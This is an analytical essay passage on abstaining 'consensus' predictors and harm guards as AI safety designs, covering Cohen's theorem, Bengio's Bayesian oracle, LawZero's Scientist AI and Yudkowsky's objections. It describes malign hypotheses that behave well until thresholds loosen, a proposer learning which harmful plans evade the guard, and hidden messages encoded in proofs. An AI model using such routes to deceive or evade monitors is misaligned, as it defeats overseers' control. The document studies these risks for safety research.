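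Suppose two malign hypotheses with the same plan share 99.8% of the weight, while an honest hypothesis and a merely confused one have 0.1% each. The confused hypothesis causes ten unnecessary requests a day. With α at 0.0001, all four are in the top set. The operators grow tired of the requests and raise α to 0.01, which stops them by removing the confused hypothesis but also removes the honest one. When the malign hypotheses make their false prediction, no hypothesis in the top set disagrees, and the system acts on the prediction without making a request.

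The operators could have tested the new setting thoroughly and found no problem. The malign hypotheses predicted as well as the honest one on all past decisions, so the test would show fewer requests and no additional errors. A long record of good performance, the usual justification for loosening the threshold, is no evidence against a hypothesis that predicts well until the threshold is loosened.

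Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not help after the change either. If the true hypothesis has a starting weight of 0.001, the theorem guarantees it at least a 99.9% chance of staying in the top set when α is 0.000001, but guarantees nothing when α is 0.01. If the operators lowered α again before the false prediction had its effect, the predictor would again abstain when the true hypothesis disagreed with the others in the top set.

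The danger remains even if Cohen is right to doubt that malign hypotheses would deliberately wear the operators down. In the example, an honestly confused hypothesis causes all the requests, and commercial pressure then leads the operators to lower the abstention threshold, so the malign hypotheses need only wait.

Operators who want fewer requests have safer options. They can supply more records of the demonstrator's decisions, which would refute the confused hypothesis without removing the honest one, or give the system better information about each case. These measures would not expose a malign hypothesis that has not yet diverged from the honest one, but they would leave in place the veto that holds it back.

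### Better scores and demanding customers

The most direct way to fix the incentives is to change the scoring. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalties for mistakes in their instructions, as some school exams do. A question might include the instruction to answer only if more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points. They want existing benchmarks, including widely used programming tests, to adopt the change, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while every major leaderboard rewarded guessing.

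A 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests that the change could work. When they stated the scoring rule in each question, the consistency check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, they told the models never to abstain and used the check to choose the better of two answers. A developer competing on these scores would have a reason to adopt the check rather than avoid it. The market has already moved somewhat in this direction, since version 4.2 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index includes AA-Omniscience among its ten components.

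However, even a reformed benchmark wouldn't reward a very low α. A penalty of 9 justifies abstaining below 90% confidence, but a consensus predictor with α at 0.0001 may abstain at 99.99% confidence. Most of these abstentions would lower its score. To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 questions without an error. A malign hypothesis could answer all of them correctly, because a false answer on a test wouldn't change the world.

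Customers who pay for reliability can support a higher abstention threshold than general benchmarks do. A hospital or an engineering firm may lose far more from a wrong answer than it gains from a right one, and developers can offer such customers a model that abstains more often. Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that at least one developer can build such a model. Reliability sells best where customers can check it, for example by comparing a year of diagnoses with later test results.

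Competition works less well for rare disasters. Customers can't observe the difference between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, and what they are willing to pay reflects only their own losses, not those of the millions of other people a false prediction could harm. Kalai and colleagues note that users seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a real question, so a developer usually has to guess what λ they would choose.

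### Liability and regulation

Liability can bring the developer's λ closer to the true one by making the developer pay for harm to customers and others. Suppose a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, so the right threshold is 99%. If the developer expects to pay for only 5% of the harm, its λ is about 5 and its threshold is 83%. Clear rules on who is responsible, and records for tracing harm to a prediction, would raise the threshold.

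Liability is weakest for the largest harms. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay at most 1% of it. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer has a reason to inspect the system and charge more for a lower abstention threshold. But insurers also have limited funds, and nobody can sue after a catastrophe that destroys the courts.

A regulator could avoid this problem by setting the threshold in advance. It might set a maximum α for power grids and no limit for restaurant recommendations. If every competitor must follow the same rule, none loses customers to a rival with a looser threshold. The rule would also need to cover any unrestricted systems that could replace the predictor, or developers would respond in the way Shimi feared.

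Inspectors would have to examine the hypotheses as well as α. In the earlier three-hypothesis example, a developer could leave out hypothesis B from the beginning, which would make the system defer less often, just as raising α would, without changing its official α. Counting how often a system abstains wouldn't reveal this either, because wording alone can make a system abstain often even when its threshold has almost no effect, as Moon's experiment illustrates.

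### Agreements between developers

Developers could also agree to keep their thresholds strict. In the race model, an agreement to share profits would reduce enmity, because a rival's success would be worth nearly as much as one's own. With a lead of 0.2, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.2 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to zero. An agreement only on α would set a minimum safety level, but each party would need to verify that the others were complying, and α is a single number in a company's own software that someone could change in seconds.

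Some AI labs' safety policies have explicitly accounted for competitors who don't cooperate. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, let the company reduce its safeguards if another developer released a system with high-risk capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

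The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Both provisions concerned safeguards in general, and neither mentioned an abstention threshold.

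If a developer applied the same reasoning to α, staying slightly stricter than a careless competitor could provide no protection. Suppose the competitor sets α at 0.01, the developer responds by raising its own from 0.0001 to 0.009, and the honest hypothesis has 0.1% of the weight. The developer's system is still stricter, but the honest hypothesis has no veto in either. The argument that one company adds little risk also fails, because each system could make its own false prediction.

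Developers do sometimes delay releasing a model. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version out of concern that people would misuse it, for example to produce misleading news articles. It then released progressively larger versions and published the full model that November.

A company willing to withhold a model altogether might also accept a model that defers on some decisions, since that gives up less. But OpenAI had no commercial product when it withheld GPT-2, so waiting cost it little revenue. It could also see the danger in the text that GPT-2 produced. The developers of a consensus predictor would get no such warning if its malign hypotheses behaved well until α was raised.

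## Ways to get new work from a predictor that abstains

Besides raising α, developers could get more work out of a consensus predictor by using models that overlap more, training a predictor on synthetic worlds, or pressing for rules that bind their competitors. They could also keep the strict rule and give the predictor different work. A predictor that would defer on a new task as a whole might still do most of the task's parts, assess a plan that another system has written, or work on problems whose answers a machine can check.

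### Dividing a new task into familiar steps

Amplification means using many calls to an imitator to do something that a single call could not. Suppose a hospital needs a treatment plan for an unknown virus. An imitator of one of its doctors would probably defer if asked for the whole plan. But the doctor could break the problem into smaller questions, such as which known viruses have a similar structure, what existing drugs do to them, and which doses proved safe in earlier trials. Other copies of the imitator can answer these questions or divide them further. Each smaller question resembles ones the doctor has handled many times, so the imitator's hypotheses are more likely to agree on the answer.

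Christiano's version, iterated distillation and amplification, repeats this process. A person works with many copies of an imitator as assistants. Developers train a new imitator to predict what the person and the assistants produce together, and copies of it become the assistants for the next round. If each round lets the person handle a task ten times as large, three rounds are enough for a task a thousand times as large.

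Breaking a new task into smaller questions assumes that the task can be divided into familiar parts, and deciding how to divide it may be the least familiar step. If nothing in a doctor's record shows which of two drugs she would choose, a user can ask the predictor ten separate questions about side effects, but somebody still has to weigh the answers.

Small chances of deferral also add up over a long task. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 1% chance of being deferred to a human, the chance of finishing without human help is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

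| Chance of deferring at each step | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps without a human | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.1 |

The system in the first row has little hope of finishing the task alone, but if a person is available, that person has to make only ten of the 1,000 decisions. Those ten may well include how to divide the task and which of the two drugs to choose, which the hospital would probably want a doctor to decide anyway.

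The time lost to waiting depends on whether the calls run one after another or at the same time. Suppose one call divides the task into ten parts, each part is divided into ten more, and each of those into ten again, for 1,111 calls in all. If each call has a 1% chance of deferring to a person, about 11 will defer. If every call had to wait for the one before and each answer took an hour, the task would lose about 11 hours. If all the calls at one level run at the same time and several people can answer at once, the task loses less than two hours on average, because about 10 of the 11 deferrals are at the lowest level and can be answered in the same hour.

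Real deferrals would be correlated. A single disagreement about the doctor's attitude to untested drugs could stop dozens of steps, though one answer might then allow all of them to proceed.

### Drift over repeated rounds

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Shimi worried that the theorem covers only one imitator learning from one demonstrator. Amplification repeats this process to produce a series of imitators, each trained to imitate a team that includes copies of the previous one. Every imitator could stay close to its own demonstrator while the series drifted further and further from the original person.

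Kosoy did not consider this problem fatal. The theorem already covers imitation over a long period, and extra rounds in effect only lengthen that period. Designers can compensate by making the learning more cautious, so "there is a cost, but it's bounded". Cohen thought the bounds for successive rounds should chain together, but added that they "would definitely grow".

Some of the extra work from using more rounds is easy to calculate. Suppose the designers will accept a 1% chance that a true hypothesis ever drops out of the top set. With one round, α can be a hundredth of that hypothesis's starting weight. With ten rounds, each round can use only a tenth of that 1%, so α has to be ten times smaller. The theorem's limit on deferrals then becomes a thousand times larger in each round. In a problem as simple as the travel agent's, the actual increase would be about ten more answers for each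 taste still in doubt.

More frequent deferrals also loosen the limit on how far a long chain of decisions can depart from the demonstrator's behavior. As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the total probability of an action is at most (1 + *q*) times the demonstrator's, where *q* is the chance of deferring. The *q* is added because the demonstrator may also take the action after a deferral. Over 1,000 steps with *q* at 1%, the limit for a particular sequence of actions is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times the demonstrator's probability. With *q* at 0.1%, the limit is only about 2.7 times.

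If the demonstrator would cause a disaster one time in a billion, a factor of 21,000 raises the limit to about one in 48,000. This is a worst case, but it fits Christiano's remark that a tree of *N* calls may need an excess of no more than about 1/*N* per call. Christiano expected the number of questions to grow at least in proportion to the inverse of that excess, and Cohen doubted that slower growth was possible. A project with ten times as many calls would then need at least ten times as many questions, so amplification would save human work mainly when later projects can reuse what the imitator has learned. Cohen had not proved that the method can achieve such a small excess. The closest bound in his paper had a constant factor of about 40 and depended on the starting weight of the truth, which he thought was probably a weakness of the proof rather than the algorithm.

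Realizability becomes harder to defend with each round. In the second round, the true hypothesis has to describe a person together with perhaps a thousand imitators, and in the third, a person with a thousand such teams. Kosoy acknowledged that the team soon becomes too complex to simulate exactly. Kosoy proposed addressing this with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can describe some parts of reality and leave the rest unspecified, but in this discussion had only "some notion" of how it would apply.

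Kosoy also pointed out that an imitator predicting what a researcher would write after ten more years of work has to account for the possibility that an unaligned AI has taken over by then and is doing the writing. Its prediction could then include that AI's output. Using many imitators that each predict one ordinary day of work avoids this problem, but only for tasks that colleagues could divide up and work on in parallel.

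The safety of the structure depends on the person being imitated. Cohen and Hutter argue that a person is a safe basis for it, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would obviously be a poor imitation. However, we can't judge a thousand fast copies working together this way, because they have no human counterpart. Another commenter on Cohen's post thought that amplifying imitations of people probably wouldn't work, because people have bad safety properties to begin with.

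### Requiring agreement only about harm

The consensus rule requires hypotheses to agree on what to do, but a less demanding rule requires them to agree only that an action is safe. Another system, which can be as inventive as its developers like, proposes the action, and a guard blocks it if any plausible hypothesis gives it too high a chance of causing harm. Suppose three hypotheses give a new drug a 90%, 50% and 20% chance of curing a patient, but all of them put the chance of serious harm below 1%. A guard that tolerates a 1% risk of serious harm would let a doctor try the drug, even though the hypotheses disagree widely about whether it will work.

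Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, analyse a guard of this kind. It uses the same top set as the imitator, except that the hypotheses now describe the world instead of a demonstrator. With *C* as the highest acceptable risk, the guard blocks an action if

highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the top set gives the action > *C*.

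They compare the hypotheses to a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but if the committee acts on its most alarming estimate, it can't understate the danger. If the true hypothesis starts with weight *w* and α is less than δ × *w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the guard's estimate, however long the system runs.

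If the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, a simpler guard also works eventually. It uses only the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are not independent, because they depend on its earlier actions.

Bengio and colleagues tested both guards on a game in which an agent chooses among the ten arms of a slot machine for up to 25 turns. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a business whose profits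 conflict with safety.

The guard starts by assigning equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible lists of rewarded features. An arm with five features therefore has an expected reward of 2.5. But when α is very small, the top set includes the hypothesis that all ten features are rewarded, so the guard has to assess the arm as if its reward were 5.

The results for different settings, over 10,000 games, resemble the charge of uselessness in miniature. With α close to zero, the guard blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died and earned little. With α close to one, it blocked hardly anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a guard that simply averages the hypotheses, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. For the theorem to promise 99% reliability in this game, α would have to be below about 0.00001, which puts all 1,024 hypotheses in the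 top set at the start. (The simpler guard was similarly cautious, although the game doesn't meet its assumptions.)

The choice of *C* mattered even for a guard with perfect knowledge of the hidden list. That guard almost eliminated deaths when *C* was low enough, but allowed many when *C* was 10%. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The guard's task is harder in this game than it would be in many real jobs, because harm and reward are the same quantity and the agent has no mentor. A consensus predictor learns from each deferral, but when this guard blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done. If it blocks all ten arms, the game ends. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among the open problems and suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

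A mentor would not remove the contrived variants, though. If even one short variant predicts that an untried action will cause a catastrophe, the guard will block that action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that simple theories may wrongly predict harm even if they fit an arbitrarily large dataset. Ordinary hypotheses will often all predict that an action is harmless even when they differ on whether it is best, so the guard can allow more new work than the consensus rule. That advantage could vanish if the collection of hypotheses is broad and α is tiny.

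The same caution can help when the guard's own information is at risk. One hypothesis may predict when harm happens, and another when the records show harm. No evidence can distinguish them as long as the recording system works. With a small enough α, both stay in the top set, so if the first hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the guard can block the first attempt to tamper.

A capable system that proposes actions might also get past the guard by learning which harmful plans get low risk estimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar guard for general AI agents but leaves open whether it could guarantee safety if an agent hid its goals. The paper suggests that stronger guarantees would require limits on how developers build the agent.

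### Scientist AI in 2026

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing such a guard as part of a system called Scientist AI. Its July 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describes a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. A second component, the Explainer, suggests hypotheses that might explain the evidence, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. Any planning or action takes place in separate code that people can audit.

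LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the guard with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this number, the system estimates a 30% chance that the release would lead to harm and compares this with the chance of harm if it released nothing. The difference is too large, so the user receives only a symbol meaning "no prediction".

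The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that harm occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't. On this scale, a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as a rise from 20% to 33%. A guard with a low threshold could therefore withhold even a very useful answer because it would double a tiny risk. The paper sets a floor for very small probabilities, so changes below it don't count.

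A minority hypothesis has less influence on this guard than on the 2024 version. The 2024 guard uses the most alarming estimate from a top set of hypotheses, while the Predictor approximates the weighted average of all hypotheses. Suppose the risk without an answer is 1%, and a hypothesis with 0.1% of the weight predicts that the answer would certainly cause harm while the others predict no change. The 2024 guard would estimate the risk at 100% if that hypothesis was in its top set. The average rises only to 1.1%, an increase of about 0.1 in log-odds, which is below a moderate threshold. If the risk without an answer were one in a million, the same hypothesis would raise the log-odds by nearly 7 and almost certainly stop the release. The new design may answer more questions, but it no longer guarantees that a minority of hypotheses that correctly predict harm can block a dangerous answer.

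Its safety argument relies on training instead. The developers never reward the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, only for matching the evidence. The paper then proves that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*bad × *R*shell.

*R*shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same level of error. *C*bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. According to the paper, *R*shell should be tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot has to get 100 harmful replies past the guard for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 errors. But the theorem does not assume independence, and nobody can calculate *R*shell or *C*bad directly.

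That argument covers harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, but not harms from honest mistakes or misuse. On a new task, honest mistakes may be the most likely source of harm, because the evidence may not yet reveal the danger. The paper leaves open whether even an ideal Predictor could recognize the hazards from the available data.

The guard also rests on the assumption that abstaining is the cautious choice. According to the paper, situations where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. These would include hospitals in an epidemic and cars stopped in an intersection.

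Small risks can also add up over a long project. If 1,000 releases each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, the total increase could be as much as 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. One option in the paper is to divide a fixed risk budget among the releases. Keeping the odds from more than doubling would limit each release to an increase of about 0.0007, so a guard for a long project would have to be much stricter about every step.

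LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents its result as showing no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of accuracy, but a perfectly accurate system can still withhold most of its useful answers. The paper reports no experiments and leaves testing its assumptions to future work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guard for other companies' AI systems. One of the most useful things to measure will be how often the guard withholds harmless answers.

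### Checking the result instead of the predictor

People can use some new work without trusting the system that produced it. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. If a system writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, people can accept the result without knowing how the system found it or what else it might do.

No demonstrator can show an imitator how to solve a problem that nobody has solved. Models that would write very different proofs also have almost no overlap, so consensus sampling would abstain. A proof checker removes the need for a demonstrator or for agreement between models, because it would reject a false step even if a malign hypothesis proposed the proof.

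The method assumes that the checker has no exploitable faults and that the formal statement means what people think it means. Many experts can examine the statement of a famous theorem, which is far shorter than the proof, but specifying what new software should do can be as hard as writing the program. For example, a checker can show that a hospital's scheduling program never books two operations in one room at the same time, but it can't show that the specification includes the rule about cleaning the room between operations.

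A correct result, such as a proof, can also contain a hidden message. Each choice between two equally valid ways to write a step can encode one bit, and a long proof has many such choices. Developers worried about this could ask for a shorter proof or have a simple program rewrite it. They could also publish only the fact that the theorem is true, but mathematicians usually want the proof too.

Mechanical checking does more to weaken the case against safe AI than to support the use of abstaining predictors. If a checker can catch every harmful error, developers can generate candidates with an unrestricted system and gain nothing by making it abstain. An abstaining predictor is most valuable where no such checker exists.

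*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, with mathematics and program search, where a computer can often check a candidate immediately and at negligible cost. In those two fields, systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore improved results on problems that had been open for decades.

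If a system proposes 10,000 candidates and each takes a second to check, checking them all takes less than three hours. But if each needs a $50,000 laboratory experiment, testing them all costs $500 million, so somebody has to predict which ones deserve a test. That prediction is a decision about an unfamiliar case, for which the hypotheses may give different answers. Zitnik suggests that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This arrangement would suit a consensus predictor, because the scientists would make the decisions it defers anyway.

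For other decisions, the only complete test is to carry them out. No program can verify in advance whether closing a city's schools will slow an epidemic without doing unacceptable harm, whether a government should retaliate for a suspected cyberattack, or whether a company can safely release a more capable AI system. Engineers can check parts of some decisions, such as whether a plan to reroute electricity would overload any line in their model of the grid, but the model may be wrong in the conditions that made the plan necessary.

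### Using the system for one project

Kosoy responded to the problem of many systems stopping at once by proposing to begin with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world. Kosoy expected it to find better solutions than people could. A predictor that abstains too often to run the economy might still be useful for completing one important piece of research.

A project like this can handle many deferrals. Suppose it involves 100,000 decisions over a year and the system defers on 2% of them, producing 2,000 questions, or eight per working day. If each takes half an hour, one person can answer them all in four hours a day, and few would be urgent. A million machines, each with the same workload, would produce two billion questions a year. The project could also use a hundred times as much computing, which would make a mass-market product too expensive.

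A safe research project would not have to win customers, but it would have to finish before unrestricted systems could cause a disaster. If that could happen within two years, a project that needs ten would be too late. The research would also produce only recommendations, which governments and companies would still have to accept and carry out.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against plans of this type in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He says that building a weak, safe system doesn't remove the danger, because other developers will later build stronger ones. Somebody therefore has to use AI to stop everyone else from building a system that destroys the world. According to Yudkowsky, nobody has named an act that would achieve this, that a system could perform while too weak to be dangerous, and that people couldn't already perform without AI. He concludes that no such act exists.

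He applies the same reasoning to plans that people would check before carrying out. He argues that if people could foresee all the effects of a plan, the system that wrote it would have to be weaker than they are in that field. A plan strong enough to change the situation would depend on facts that its checkers don't know.

The argument is a real problem for imitators. If an imitator can do only what its demonstrators could do, why haven't they already done it? One answer is that they lack time. A thousand imitators of good researchers, working day and night, could do in a year what a small field does in decades, even if a human could have made each decision. People can't do that today without AI. Yudkowsky could reply that a group this powerful no longer counts as weak, and that its safety depends on the unproved claim that many safe steps add up to a safe project.

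Mechanical proof checking is another way to get new work from the predictor, because it lets people rely on proofs they couldn't have found themselves. This does not refute Yudkowsky, because a new theorem doesn't usually stop anyone from building a dangerous system. A verified design for a safe and competitive AI might do more, since developers could adopt it voluntarily. But nobody has yet written a formal definition of "safe" that a checker could verify a design against.

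Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on how much a single system has to accomplish. If it must stop every other developer, a predictor that defers whenever a plausible hypothesis disagrees is a poor candidate, because at least one would almost certainly disagree about an act that drastic. If regulation or agreements already restrain most developers, a smaller contribution could be enough, such as a better way to test models or to verify that a competitor is complying with an agreement. Failing to think of a weak act that would be decisive is some evidence that none exists, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that many modest pieces of safe work could together make a disaster less likely.
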